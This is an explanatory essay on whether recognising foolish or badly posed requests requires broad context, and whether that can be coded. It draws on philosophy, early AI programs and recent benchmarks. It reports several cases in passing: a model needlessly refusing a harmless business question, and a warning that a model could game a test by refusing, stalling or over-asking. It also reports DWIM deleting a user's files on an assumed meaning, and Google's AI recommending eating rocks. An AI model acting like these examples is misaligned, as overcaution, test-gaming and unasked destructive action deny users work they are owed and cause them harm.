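# Judging That a Question Is Badly Posed: Whether AI Needs Broad Awareness of Context, and Whether That Awareness Can Be Specified in Code

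## What it means for a question to be badly posed

A question is badly posed if a listener should not answer it as it stands, because it assumes something false, leaves out information the answer depends on, or asks for something that would not serve the asker's purpose. People ask each other such questions every day, and a competent listener usually notices them. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have argued since at least the 1980s about what a machine would need to notice them too, and whether a programmer could supply it.

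Both sides of that argument have used an example from *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (Winograd and Flores, 1986), a critique of the AI of its day. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another person says yes. The first person looks, sees none, and asks where it is. The other replies, "In the cells of the eggplant."

The reply is true, since an eggplant is mostly water. But the answerer didn't consider why people ask about water in refrigerators: they are thirsty or cooking, and want something they can pour. The question doesn't state that purpose, and a stricter definition of "water" would not supply it. If a technician asked the same question while looking for sources of damp before storing film in the refrigerator, the eggplant would be exactly what the technician needed to hear about. The two cases differ in context, meaning the facts about the asker,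 the situation and the world that bear on what a request means and whether it makes sense.

The question about the water was sound, and the answerer was at fault. But the answerer lacked (or ignored) the same knowledge that a listener uses to recognize a bad question. Schneier and Raghavan, in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), treat the exchange as typical of all requests. A friend you ask for coffee will pour a cup from the pot or buy one, but won't bring a bag of raw beans or grab a stranger's cup, even though you ruled out neither. They explain that people always underspecify what they want, and that a competent person either knows enough context to guess right or knows to ask.

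If every request leaves things out, then leaving things out cannot by itself be a defect, which makes it hard to say what a badly posed question is.

### Three defects

The easiest defect to define is a false presupposition. A presupposition is a statement that must be true for a question to have any true answer. *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, classifies requests that a language model should not simply comply with. One example is a user asking when George Orwell wrote "Tom Sawyer". No year is correct, because Mark Twain wrote the book. Llama-2 7B, a small model of the time, answered the question anyway.

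Missing information is harder to identify because it depends on the listener as well as the question. Suppose someone phones a friend and asks what time the pharmacy closes, in a town with four pharmacies. The question is complete if the friend knows that the caller always uses the one by the station, but not if a stranger answers the phone. Information is missing when the answer depends on it and the listener cannot get it from the context. Guessing can hide the gap. Ai2 reports that GPT-4 assumed the country was the United Kingdom when a question depended on a country it didn't name.

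The remaining kind of defective request is one that defeats its purpose when carried out literally. This report calls it a foolish request. An example is "Put the spare key in the kitchen drawer, in case I lock myself out." The instruction is clear and easy to follow, but useless, because the key will be locked inside when the asker needs it. Folklore has many such requests. Schneier and Raghavan recall King Midas, whose golden touch turned his bread and his daughter to gold, and Tithonus, whose lover won him immortality but forgot to ask for eternal youth.

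There is no sharp line between foolish requests and ordinary loose talk. Sadovsky, in *Intentions and Truth* (2008), discusses Amelia Bedelia, the housekeeper in the American children's books, whose written instructions tell her to change the towels. She alters them instead of replacing them. On what Sadovsky calls the literalist view, she followed the instructions, whatever her employer intended. A contextualist replies that she did not, because the circumstances settled which kind of changing the employer meant. On either view, a sensible reading was available and Amelia only needed to choose it. In the spare key example, there is no better reading to choose, because the asker really does mean the kitchen drawer, so a helpful listener has to question the plan.

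Ai2's classification lists the first two defects under incomplete requests, and also includes several categories that concern the answerer more than the question.

| Kind of request | Example | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| False presupposition | When Orwell wrote "Tom Sawyer" | Correct the assumption |
| Underspecified | A question that depends on an unnamed country | Ask, or cover several possibilities |
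| Unsupported | Events after the model's training data end | Admit the limit; decline or answer in part |
| Indeterminate | What the best country is | Point out that there is no single answer; summarise views or decline |
| Humanizing | What it is like for the model to be human | Depends on the product; a general assistant should not play along |
| Unsafe | Requests that risk dangerous misinformation or a breach of privacy | Refuse |

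An unsupported question may be a good one to ask somebody else, and an unsafe one may be clear, complete and well suited to the asker's purpose. The humanizing example looks like another false presupposition, this one about the model. Ai2 set out to collect reasons for a model not to comply, and only some of these are defects in the question.

The spare key request fits none of the table's rows. The asker falsely assumes that a key in the drawer will help, but this does not put the request in the first row, because only the asker's plan depends on that assumption. The Orwell question itself depends on Orwell's authorship, whereas the key can go into the drawer whether the plan is good or bad. A listener who checks only whether a request has a true answer or can be carried out will therefore find nothing wrong. This matters for the evidence because a model could do well on every row of the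 table and still put the key in the drawer.

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A58/B82), Kant writes that knowing what one may reasonably ask is "in itself a strong evidence of sagacity and intelligence". He adds that an absurd question shames the person who asks it and can also lead an unguarded listener to give an absurd answer. He illustrates this with an old joke in which one man milks a he-goat while another holds a sieve underneath.

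Kant's own example is the question "What is truth?", put to logicians as a demand for a universal test of truth. Truth is the agreement of a piece of knowledge with its object. A universal test would have to work for every piece of knowledge, whatever its object, and so ignore what each one is about. But whether knowledge agrees with its object depends on what it is about, so the demand contradicts itself. The question presupposes a test that cannot exist, and a listener can find that out by reasoning alone, without knowing anything about the person asking. Kant does allow logic to rule out whatever breaks its rules as false, but a judgement may follow all of them and still fail to agree with its object. Formal tests of whether a question is well posed have a similar limit, and the request about the key would pass most of them.

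### From noticing to replying

Between hearing a badly posed question and replying well to it there are four steps, which arguments about machines tend to treat as one.

The listener has to detect that something is wrong and work out what the asker meant. Either can happen without the other. Someone asked when Orwell wrote "Tom Sawyer" may see at once that he didn't, and still not know whether the asker wants the date of that book or of one of Orwell's. Conversely, a person who hears "turn the heating down, I'm freezing" may turn it up without noticing the slip.

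The listener then chooses to answer the question as asked, correct it, ask for more information, or decline to answer. The last three count as abstention here. Abstaining has drawbacks. Ai2 gives the example of a model that rejects a question about how to "break into" the car detailing business because it sounds like a question about burglary. Schneier and Raghavan warn that a model could get a perfect score on a carelessly built test by refusing, stalling, or asking the user too many clarifying questions. Asking can also be a slower way to help than answering. A stranger on the phone who has the opening hours of all four pharmacies might as well read them out.

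Last, the listener must be inclined to give the response that the first three steps recommend. The genie in stories may know exactly how a wish will turn out, but it is bound to obey and doesn't care whether the wish is wise. An employee who works to rule is in much the same position. Teaching either of them more about the circumstances wouldn't change how they respond.

This makes a bad reply difficult to interpret. The line about the eggplant could come from an answerer who has no idea that people drink water. It could equally come from a joker who knows what the asker wants and finds the reply funny for that reason. The same words can result from a failure at the start of the process, as with the first answerer, or at the end, as with the joker. Before taking a machine's foolish obedience as proof that it lacks context, one has to rule out that it knew what the asker wanted and gave the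 bad reply anyway.

### Two claims about context

This report examines two claims about machines. The requirement claim is that judging a request to be foolish requires a broad understanding of the circumstances. The specification claim is that nobody can formally define this understanding well enough to program it.

The spare key example gives some support to the claim that recognising a badly posed question requires broad awareness of context. To object, a listener needs to know that a locked door keeps people out, that the drawer is behind that door, and that someone who is locked out is by definition outside. The request contains none of these facts, and the next foolish request will require different ones, perhaps about gold and bread. So although each judgement may use only a few facts, the general ability to make such judgements requires many. Some philosophers go further and hold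 that any belief may bear on a judgement of this kind, a view known as holism.

Winograd and Flores's version of the specification claim is that "our implicit beliefs and assumptions cannot all be made explicit." They argue, following the philosophers Heidegger and Gadamer, that people always interpret from within a background of prior assumptions, and that this background makes interpretation possible.

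John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and spent much of his career trying to express common sense in formal logic, was unimpressed by the book. In *Winograd's vagueness*, McCarthy (1986) sided with the "rationalistic orientation" that the book attacks. He especially liked the refrigerator question, however, and conceded that some of the book's examples were a problem for the formalizations that AI had used until then. He thought that handling them properly would take a considerable extension of non-monotonic reasoning (logic in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion) and perhaps a formal theory of contexts. The half-page note contains no such treatment of the refrigerator example, so it is a statement of what McCarthy expected to be possible. Still, he could consistently grant that the example needs context and deny that context is beyond formal definition.

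Breadth and formal definability are different properties, so a task can be broad but easy to specify, or narrow but hard to specify. Whether a sentence occurs anywhere in a library depends on every book in it, but a few lines of code can check for it once the books are scanned. Recognising a friend's face takes very little knowledge of the wider world, yet hardly anyone could write down a rule for doing it. Getting from the requirement claim to the specification claim therefore takes a further premise about this particular kind of breadth.

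"Cannot all be made explicit" is a candidate for that premise, but it is too weak as it stands. Even if nobody can write out all their assumptions at once, there may be no single assumption that nobody can write out. After the reply about the eggplant, anyone can state the assumption the answerer missed, which is that the asker wanted water to drink. Winograd and Flores could reply that the failure itself reveals the missing assumption, whereas a program needs to have it beforehand. That seems right, and the better question is then whether a machine can find the few facts that matter to a case without examining all the facts it has, which is the relevance problem.

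The premise has another weakness. It assumes that knowledge gets into a machine only when someone states it.

### What "specified in code" can mean

A conservatoire can teach people to perform a Schubert sonata well, and its examination can identify fairly reliably which students are able to, but it cannot define a good performance in terms that would settle every case. Whether it has "specified" good playing depends on whether the word means a definition, a course of teaching or a test. Whether good judgment about requests has been specified depends on the same choice of meaning.

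In the strictest sense, specifying the ability in code means writing an explicit definition that determines, for any request and its circumstances, whether the request is foolish. McCarthy was optimistic about doing this, and Winograd and Flores were not. The definition has to be one that people can write down and check. Otherwise any trained language model would qualify, since it is a program that returns some verdict on every request, but nobody would say that its billions of numerical settings define foolishness.

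In a looser sense, specifying the ability in code requires only a training procedure that produces a model with it. The programmer specifies the examples and the learning method, but not the rule. Ai2 built a training set of requests paired with suitable non-compliant replies, and found that further training on it made Tulu-2 7B, another small model, less likely to comply when it should not. Ai2 also had to guard against needless refusals, and found that training on harmless look-alike requests reduced them. The result shows that such a procedure can shift behaviour on the types of request in the table. It provides no evidence about foolish requests, which the table leaves out, and newer models have long since overtaken the one tested.

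One can also specify an ability through a test for it. Ai2 set aside a collection of requests that people had checked, and used a language model to help judge the replies. Schneier and Raghavan propose testing whether the system did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. They say this requires human judgement, so code can present the cases and add up the scores, but the judges must supply the standard. A finite test also doesn't establish how a system will handle requests outside it, and a system can pass by learning the test.

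The specification claim may therefore be true in one of these senses and false in another. If no one ever manages to write the explicit definition, Winograd and Flores would be right about rules, but a training procedure might still produce a machine that objects to the kitchen drawer. If a machine did so reliably, and in cases nobody had prepared it for, that would show that the ability doesn't require the definition, but not that the definition is impossible to write.

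## Defects a program can detect from a short list of facts

Ordinary code can catch many badly posed questions, and programmers were already writing such code in the 1970s. This rules out the broad claim that noticing any bad question requires broad awareness of context, but it doesn't refute the requirement claim, which is about foolish requests.

### Definitions precise enough to check

The definition of a presupposition given earlier comes from the logic of questions, which the logician Nuel Belnap helped develop in the 1960s and 1970s. In the version he published with Thomas Steel in 1976, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a question presupposes a statement if the statement's truth is logically necessary for the question to have a true answer. For example, the question "Who was President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the country had exactly one President that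 year. "Jimmy Carter" is the correct answer and "Gerald Ford" is an incorrect one, but if the country had had no President, no name would have been correct.

This definition suggests that a program could test a question by listing the possible answers, working out what all of them imply, and looking up whether that is true. For example, every answer to "When did Orwell write 'Tom Sawyer'?" implies that Orwell wrote it, and a library catalogue is enough to show that he didn't.

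Mathematicians have a stricter standard. Jacques Hadamard coined the term "well-posed", according to *Well posed problem* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. A problem is well posed if a solution exists, there is only one, and it varies continuously with the data, so that a small enough change in the data makes only a small change in the solution.

For example, once the temperatures in a flat metal plate stop changing, they obey Laplace's equation, and the temperatures along the four edges determine the temperature at every point inside. *Well Posed PDE Problems* explains that if you remove the condition on one edge, the problem has many solutions. If you add a second, different temperature on an edge, the problem has no solution, because an edge can't be at both 20 degrees and 50 degrees.

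Continuity fails if an engineer can reach only one edge of the plate, and measures both the temperature there and how fast it changes going into the plate. In Hadamard's example, an error of sin(*nx*)/*n* in the measured rate along the edge makes the calculated temperature at depth *y* wrong by sin(*nx*) sinh(*ny*)/*n*². For *n* = 50, the measurement error never exceeds 0.02, but the error in the answer at a depth of 1 reaches about 10¹⁸, so no real instrument is accurate enough for this calculation.

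A problem with no solution resembles a question with a false presupposition, and a problem with several solutions resembles a question with missing information. Code can check for both in simple cases. For example, Gaussian elimination shows whether a set of linear equations has no solutions, one or infinitely many. But Hadamard's conditions for a well-posed problem don't cover what the solution is for, so an engineer who correctly calculates the temperature of the wrong plate has still solved a well-posed problem.

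### A query that returns nothing

By the late 1970s researchers had built programs that let people question a database in ordinary English. Kaplan, in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978), complained that most of them "stonewalled", giving precise replies that ignored what the questioner was after. In his invented example, a user asks which students got an F in a course called CIS500 in spring 1977, and the system returns the empty set. The user asks whether anyone failed, and the system answers no. The user asks how many people passed, and it answers zero. The user has to ask a fourth question, whether the course was given that term, to find out that it wasn't.

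All of those replies are true, which is why Belnap's definition doesn't cover the problem. "None" is a true answer to the question about F grades, so the question doesn't strictly presuppose that the course took place. Kaplan therefore defined a looser relation, in which a question *presumes* a statement if all its direct answers, or all but one, imply it. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" presumes that Sandy took them, because "yes" implies it, although "no" does not. Anyone who believed that Sandy had never taken them would already know the answer and have no reason to ask, so the question is evidence that the asker believes Sandy did. If Sandy didn't, a bare "no" would seem to confirm the mistake.

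Kaplan's program, CO-OP, checks for false presumptions when a query returns no results. His example is the query "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" on a database with no linguistics courses.

1. CO-OP turns the question into a diagram of the sets it mentions (students, Fs, courses, linguistics) and the relations between them. Here the diagram is a simple chain.
2. It runs the whole query. If there are any results, it prints them and stops.
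3. If there are none, it takes each connected part of the chain and runs that as a query of its own. This chain has nine such parts, from "students" alone to "Fs in linguistics courses".
4. Some parts come back empty too, in this case "linguistics courses" and "Fs in linguistics courses".
5. CO-OP picks the smallest failure, meaning one with no other failure inside it, and replies, "I don't know of any linguistics courses."

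In the CIS500 example, the part linking the course to the term would return no results, and the user would learn from one question what otherwise took four.

The procedure uses the wording of the question to determine what to check, then checks it against the database. It doesn't depend on facts about universities, so Kaplan could move it to another database unchanged. He later called the system "portable" in the title of a journal article, *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System* (1982). His sample session used a live database from the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. In it, a hypothetical head of department asks who sponsors active projects in mass storage, and CO-OP replies that it doesn't know of any projects in mass storage.

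So a program can detect a bad question and explain what is wrong with it using almost no context. Another of Kaplan's examples shows a limit of this method. "How many Bloody Marys did Bill down at the banquet?" presumes that the banquet served hard liquor. If it didn't, "zero" would be a misleading reply. But the question never mentions liquor, so no part of the diagram corresponds to that presumption, and CO-OP would be unable to check it. A person recognizes the presumption because they know that a Bloody Mary contains hard liquor.

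Later in the session the head of department asks for "the contact" at NASA Headquarters, although there is one for each project. CO-OP lists them all without correcting the question. Kaplan describes this as tolerating sloppy reference, and the full list was probably more useful than a correction. But the procedure tests only whether a set is empty, so it would miss a false assumption that there is only one of something, even where that mattered. CO-OP also could not determine whether records of who used a research centre's computers were a sensible place to look for funding.

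### Correcting what the user typed

CO-OP told users about their mistakes, while DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", fixed them. According to *Background and Acknowledgements* in a later manual, Warren Teitelman introduced DWIM in 1968 into an ancestor of Interlisp, a system for writing Lisp programs.

DWIM ("Do What I Mean") was designed to do less than its name suggests. The manual's chapter on it, *Automatic Error Correction*, describes its targets as errors that another Lisp programmer could correct "without any information about the purpose of the program". Most were misspelled names. Others were misplaced parentheses, or an 8 or 9 typed in place of a parenthesis because the user hadn't pressed the shift key.

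Within those limits, DWIM used context. *Automated programmering* (Teitelman, 1972) describes a user who defines a function called FACT with an argument called N, but types NN in one place. When the function runs, Lisp finds no value for NN, so DWIM checks the names in use inside that function, finds N, and proposes the change. If the user then types FATC, DWIM changes it to FACT, because the system keeps lists of the functions and variables each user has been working with. DWIM also had a setting for typing habits, since fast typists swap letters more often than people who hunt for each key.

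DWIM chose between candidates by closeness, which fell with the number of mismatched letters and rose with the length of the word, so PRTTYPRNT is closer to PRETTYPRINT than CS is to CONS, although both are missing two letters. If two candidates tied, as CONS and COND do for CONZ, DWIM abstained and left the error to the user. In its cautious mode, it also asked for approval before changing a user's function, but it usually went ahead if the user didn't reply within a set time.

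Teitelman wrote that DWIM almost never made a wrong correction. His usage statistics count the corrections but not the mistakes among them, so his claim is hard to assess. A better argument, from the manual, is that wrong corrections did no harm. DWIM ran only after something had gone wrong, so the user would have had to step in anyway, and could undo the correction. A footnote makes an exception for a correction that starts something destructive before the user can interrupt, and adds that this had not happened yet.

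In one piece of hacker folklore, DWIM wrongly corrected a command and deleted a user's files. *DWIM*, an entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, recounts that Teitelman added the feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC. The editor there marked backup files with a dollar sign at the end of the name, and a colleague typed "delete \*$" to clear out the old ones. There were no backup files, so DWIM displayed a message that it was assuming he meant "delete \*" and began deleting every file on the disk. He stopped it after losing about half a dozen. The entry also claims that DWIM suited Teitelman's own typing mistakes but often handled other people's badly. The story may be embellished, but it is plausible.

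The colleague had typed his command correctly, but it presumed that there were some backup files, and there were none. The right reply was the kind CO-OP gave, such as "I don't know of any backup files." DWIM, which Teitelman had designed to repair misspellings, treated the false presumption as one. The correction was excellent judged by spelling alone, since the two commands differ by a single character, but seeing that it was terrible requires knowing what deleting does and that hardly anyone wants to delete everything. The manual's defence fails here as well, because it depended on the user being able to undo the damage.

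### Finding the missing fact

A program can detect missing information in a similar way. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether language models can tell what they need to ask. It treats a question as a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of variables, the values each can take, rules connecting them, the values already known, and a target variable the user wants to find. The question is underspecified if the rules and the known values don't determine the target. *QuestBench* covers problems where one more value would be enough.

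One of their examples is "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many eggs does she have now?" Call the number she started with *x*₀, the number she ate *x*₁ and the number left *y*. Then:

*y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁, and *x*₁ = 1.

A program can find out what to ask by working backwards from the target, *y*, which depends on *x*₀ and *x*₁. The value of *x*₁ is already known, but *x*₀, the number of eggs Janet started with, is not given, and no other equation supplies it. Any value for *x*₀ would settle *y*. For example, if Janet started with six eggs, she has five left. So the program should ask how many eggs she had to begin with.

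Li and colleagues gave models a list of possible questions for each problem and scored them on whether they picked a right one. For comparison, they ran breadth-first search, a standard procedure that checks everything one step away, then two steps away, and so on up to a fixed depth.

| Task set | What is missing | Best model | Search to depth 5 | Search to depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-Q | A fact about an imaginary person, needed to settle a claim about her | 49.9% | 80.6% | 99.8% |
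| Planning-Q | A fact about how some blocks are stacked, needed to find the shortest plan | 47.3% | 27.2% | 93.9% |
| GSME-Q | A quantity in a school maths problem, given as equations | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GSM-Q | The same, given in words | 94.1% | 100% | 100% |

(Some of the Planning-Q problems were complete, and the right choice was to ask nothing.)

The tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models had trouble with Logic-Q even when they could do the logic. When Li and colleagues kept only the problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact, the scores hardly changed. In a separate test on Planning-Q, models could reply "not sure" instead of giving a plan. That was the right reply to 41.8% of the problems, but three of the leading models, prompted without examples or step-by-step reasoning, gave it to fewer than 5%.

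Newer models are better at noticing that a problem is missing facts than at identifying which facts are missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to problems with several missing facts and ran it on models including GPT-5, because the original style of maths problem had become too easy to be informative. On the logic problems, models mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one only 0.6% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number missing more than four times as often as they overestimated it, and no model picked out exactly the right facts in more than 40% of cases when it had to judge for itself how many it needed.

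The search algorithm's results matter more than the models' scores for the claim that judging a question requires broad awareness of context. An algorithm with no knowledge of eggs or people nearly always finds the missing fact if it searches deep enough. However, it needs the problem as equations, and Li and colleagues hired people to translate the maths problems into that form. They also discarded any problem that these annotators found ambiguous or answered differently from the original answer key. People had therefore done much of the work that depends on context before the search began.

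### What the programs take for granted

CO-OP, DWIM and the search procedure all work in a closed domain, with a listed set of facts and a fixed purpose. Each of these restrictions partly replaces a human listener's use of context.

In a closed domain, anything absent from the records or the rules is false or doesn't matter. CO-OP's corrections are reliable only if that assumption holds. If the registrar hasn't entered the spring courses yet, CO-OP will correct a user who was right, though its wording, "I don't know of any", stops short of saying there are none. Janet's equation has the same weakness, since it holds only if nothing else happened to the eggs. If she also dropped two, the program will still ask how many she started with, subtract one, and give a wrong answer with no sign of a problem. Huang and colleagues leave missing rules and unknown constraints to future work. These look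 much harder than missing values, because a program can check each variable on a list but can't check rules that nobody wrote down.

Even in a closed domain, a program needs a way to choose which facts to check. A database might well record that the banquet served only wine, and what a Bloody Mary contains. To correct the question about Bill, the program would have to combine those two records and ignore the seating plan and the ticket price. Nobody has a list of everything that might matter to a question about a party. The programs described here avoid having to choose because their lists are short enough for a computer to try every item. DWIM's spelling lists typically had 20 to 50 words, and a Logic-Q problem has about 38 variables on average.

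The user's purpose is fixed too. CO-OP assumes that users want the records they describe, DWIM that they want their program to run, and QuestBench that they want the value of the target. None of the three would therefore detect a problem with the request to leave the spare key in the kitchen drawer, because the key and the drawer both exist, nothing is misspelled and no information is missing.

A programmer could catch it, though, with a planning program of the sort that solves block-stacking puzzles. The program would need the goal of getting the asker indoors and six facts: the asker is outside, the door is locked, only the key opens it, the key is in the drawer, the drawer is inside, and nobody can pick up an object in a room they can't enter. This problem is no harder than stacking blocks, and the program will try the available actions and find that no sequence of them works.

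Recognizing this request as foolish doesn't require broad understanding once someone has written down the right six facts and the purpose. But the programmer could choose those six from everything that is true of the house and its owner only because they had already seen what was wrong with the plan.

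## The argument that judging a request draws on everything one knows

A program can find the flaw in the spare key request once someone has given it the right six facts. Choosing the facts is harder. From the 1970s onwards several philosophers argued that no list drawn up beforehand could cover what such judgements need, because they may draw on anything a person knows. The philosophers were writing about thought in general. Applied to foolish requests, their argument goes like this:

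1. A request is foolish only relative to a purpose and a situation.
2. Any fact may bear on whether the request would serve that purpose in that situation.
3. How much a fact counts depends on what else the listener believes, so the verdict depends on how the listener's beliefs fit together.
4. Therefore no fixed list of facts is enough to judge every request.

The first premise follows from what "foolish" means here. The second, that any fact may matter, is easy to support with examples. Suppose the catch on the kitchen window is broken and the drawer is just below it. The asker can reach in from outside, so the drawer is a good place for the key after all. If a glazier repaired the catch yesterday, the request is foolish again. Someone listing useful facts about keys would be unlikely to think of the window catch, and the next case will depend on a different fact.

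The case of a listener who knows nothing about the window shows why the beliefs have to fit together. The asker either has made a mistake or knows a way into the house. A mistake is more likely if the asker is half asleep, and a way in is more likely if the asker is a locksmith who has lived there for thirty years. None of these facts is about the key, and if all of them are true, the listener has to weigh them against each other.

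### Fodor on perception and thought

The best-known defence of this holism came from Jerry Fodor, who himself thought the mind was a kind of computer. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perception relies on modules, special-purpose systems with access to only a limited store of information. His evidence, summarised in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), included the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The illusion persists even after you measure the lines, so what you know about them must not be reaching the system that sees them. Fodor thought this was sensible, because an animal that saw what it expected or hoped to see would not survive long.

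He thought that forming beliefs works in the opposite way, and took science as his model. He called belief formation *isotropic*, meaning that anything you know may be relevant to anything you are trying to decide. He suggested that even botany might constrain astronomy, and it does, because the carbon in tree rings preserves a record of ancient solar storms.

He also called belief formation *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that the support for a belief depends on the whole system of beliefs. Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the same observations, or the one that requires less change to what they already accept. To find out how much a claim would change your other beliefs, you have to examine those beliefs as well as the claim.

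This is a problem for computation as Fodor understood it, which works on sentence-like representations according to their form. A program can go from "the door is locked and the key is inside" to "the key is inside" by looking at that one sentence. But the form of a sentence doesn't show whether adding it would make a theory simpler, because the same sentence may simplify one theory and complicate another. The program could treat all its beliefs as one enormous representation, but examining all of it every time would take far too long. And if anything may be relevant, the programmer can't safely leave anything out to save time.

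Some AI researchers had tried to shorten the search through everything one knows by using "scripts" and "frames", stored outlines of familiar situations. Fodor dismissed these as "jumped-up habits" that missed what was most puzzling about thinking. In 1983 he wrote that cognitive science had made "approximately no progress" on thought and the formation of beliefs, and he suspected that the absence of modules was the reason. That was a fair description of the field, but a lack of progress is weak evidence that something is impossible, and such evidence goes out of date.

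### Three robots and a bomb

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained the difficulty with a story in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows that, but hasn't worked out that the bomb will come along with the battery.

Its designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes.

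The designers therefore teach their third robot, R2D1, to identify irrelevant implications and ignore them. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When they shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, adding each one to a list as soon as it finds it irrelevant, and the bomb goes off again.

R1's plan has the same fault as the request about the key. R1D1 could have found the fault but ran out of time, and more knowledge would not have helped. Dennett imagines giving R1D1 the correct probability of everything it might notice after acting, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon and a 0.999996 chance that there will be no live elephants in the room. R1D1 would still have to find the probability about the bomb among all the others.

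R2D1 fails because it has to consider a fact before it can label it irrelevant, so the labelling takes as long as the work it was supposed to save. Dennett takes a related point from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, that in ordinary logic a new axiom can only add conclusions. A programmer who adds axioms about relevance will therefore still get all the useless theorems, plus theorems about how useless they are. Dennett concludes that a robot must ignore most of what it knows without first going through it to decide what to ignore.

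Dennett called this the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had coined that name in 1969 for the much narrower problem of stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden. A program whose rules state only that painting changes colour and moving changes position can't conclude that the object is still blue, because nothing rules out that moving it changed its colour. The programmer can add a rule for each property that each action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need almost 100,000 rules.

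Logicians have since found more compact ways to state such rules and have more or less solved the narrow problem. The relevance problem remains, because even with a compact rule that moving a wagon doesn't change the colour of the walls, a robot still needs a way to decide whether to think about the walls. Philosophers have also used the name "frame problem" for other difficulties, and Chow (2013) distinguishes six versions.

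### Dreyfus on understanding as a skill

One could try to solve the relevance problem by writing down which facts matter in which contexts. The encyclopedia's example is a robot taking a cup out of a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup can now hold tea, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now clear.

Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, objected that the robot would first have to recognise which context it was in. It could do so only from relevant features of the scene, but which features are relevant depends on a wider context. A kettle and two cups on a kitchen table suggest that someone is about to have tea, but the same objects in a shop window do not. So the robot also has to recognise kitchens and shops, which raises the same difficulty. Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts".

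He avoided this problem by denying that understanding a situation consists of knowing facts about it. Like Winograd and Flores, he took from Heidegger the idea that people cope with the world through familiarity gained by practice. For example, people stand at a comfortable distance from each other without knowing what the distance is, and move closer in a noisy room without following any rule they could state. Similarly, someone who has been locked out before may wince at the words "kitchen drawer" before they can explain what is wrong.

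This is a good description of how such judgements feel, but it doesn't explain how people make them. Dennett compares philosophers who stop there to people who explain how a magician saws a woman in half by saying that he only appears to do it. His own example is making a late-night turkey sandwich, which takes no noticeable thought. Yet he would have acted differently if someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned or the plate was dirty. His behaviour was sensitive to that information, so something in him must have been using it, however quickly and unconsciously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly complains that Dreyfus never explains how familiarity lets people work out what is relevant.

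The objection also counts against some machines more than others. If understanding is a skill, a programmer can't supply it as a list of statements, but a machine might acquire it through practice. Dreyfus complained that Rodney Brooks's robots, which worked without detailed internal descriptions of the world, responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. He preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's account of the brain, in which past experience shapes patterns of activity that sort the possible responses, without anyone having to write the patterns down.

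### How many rocks to eat

Sometimes a listener needs context to tell whether the asker wants an answer at all. In 2024, when people asked Google how many rocks they should eat, its AI Overviews feature, which puts a machine-written answer above the search results, told them to eat at least one small rock a day. The advice came from a satirical article in *The Onion* that another website had republished.

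*Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (Sarkar, 2025) argues that the people who asked Google how many rocks to eat already knew they should eat none. They had read about Google's silly answer and wanted to see it, and perhaps post a screenshot. If Google had corrected the answer to "none", they would have been disappointed. Sarkar therefore calls the silly answer superficially incorrect but "discursively" correct, meaning that it suited the conversation they wanted to have.

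But a pregnant woman with pica, a craving for things that aren't food, could type the same six words and mean them, and the wording alone wouldn't distinguish her from the jokers. The date of the question helps, because Google stated that practically nobody had asked it before the screenshots spread. So a news story about a search engine is evidence about what someone means by a question about diet. Fodor's claim that anything may be relevant predicts such connections, and a programmer listing facts about food and stones probably wouldn't have included the news story.

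Sarkar's estimate that "probably zero" of the people who asked needed the advice is a plausible guess. He accepts that such answers, especially less absurd ones, could mislead people who don't share the background. Giving a silly answer to a sincere asker, who might break a tooth or worse, is also a more serious mistake than giving a sensible answer to someone who wanted a joke. A reply that nobody should eat rocks, perhaps acknowledging the joke, would be acceptable for both. A system could give it without knowing which of them was asking, so it needs the full context only to give the best reply.

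### People don't consider everything either

Holism may describe a standard that nobody meets. Dennett admits that intelligent people overlook large flaws in their plans, such as an easily foreseeable obstacle to moving a piano. He suggests they manage by remembering stories about fools who painted themselves into corners, and by checking their progress as they go. He cites no experiments for this, but most readers can think of examples.

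Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, go further and reject the standard that being rational means using all the relevant evidence. They imagine you are cooking dinner for your grandmother. You choose osso buco, a veal dish, because she likes Italian food, praises a restaurant that specialises in it, and complains that you always serve her kedgeree. But you have forgotten that she once said you couldn't get good veal any more. They conclude that people use some, but never all, of the relevant evidence available to them. They also ask why, if being rational required using all of it, evidence in your memory should count but evidence in libraries should not.

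So a machine doesn't have to consider everything to judge requests as well as people do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor answered that pointing to human limits doesn't explain where those limits fall. This seems right, because a robot that considered six random facts about the house would be as limited as a person who thinks of the right six, but it would be useless.

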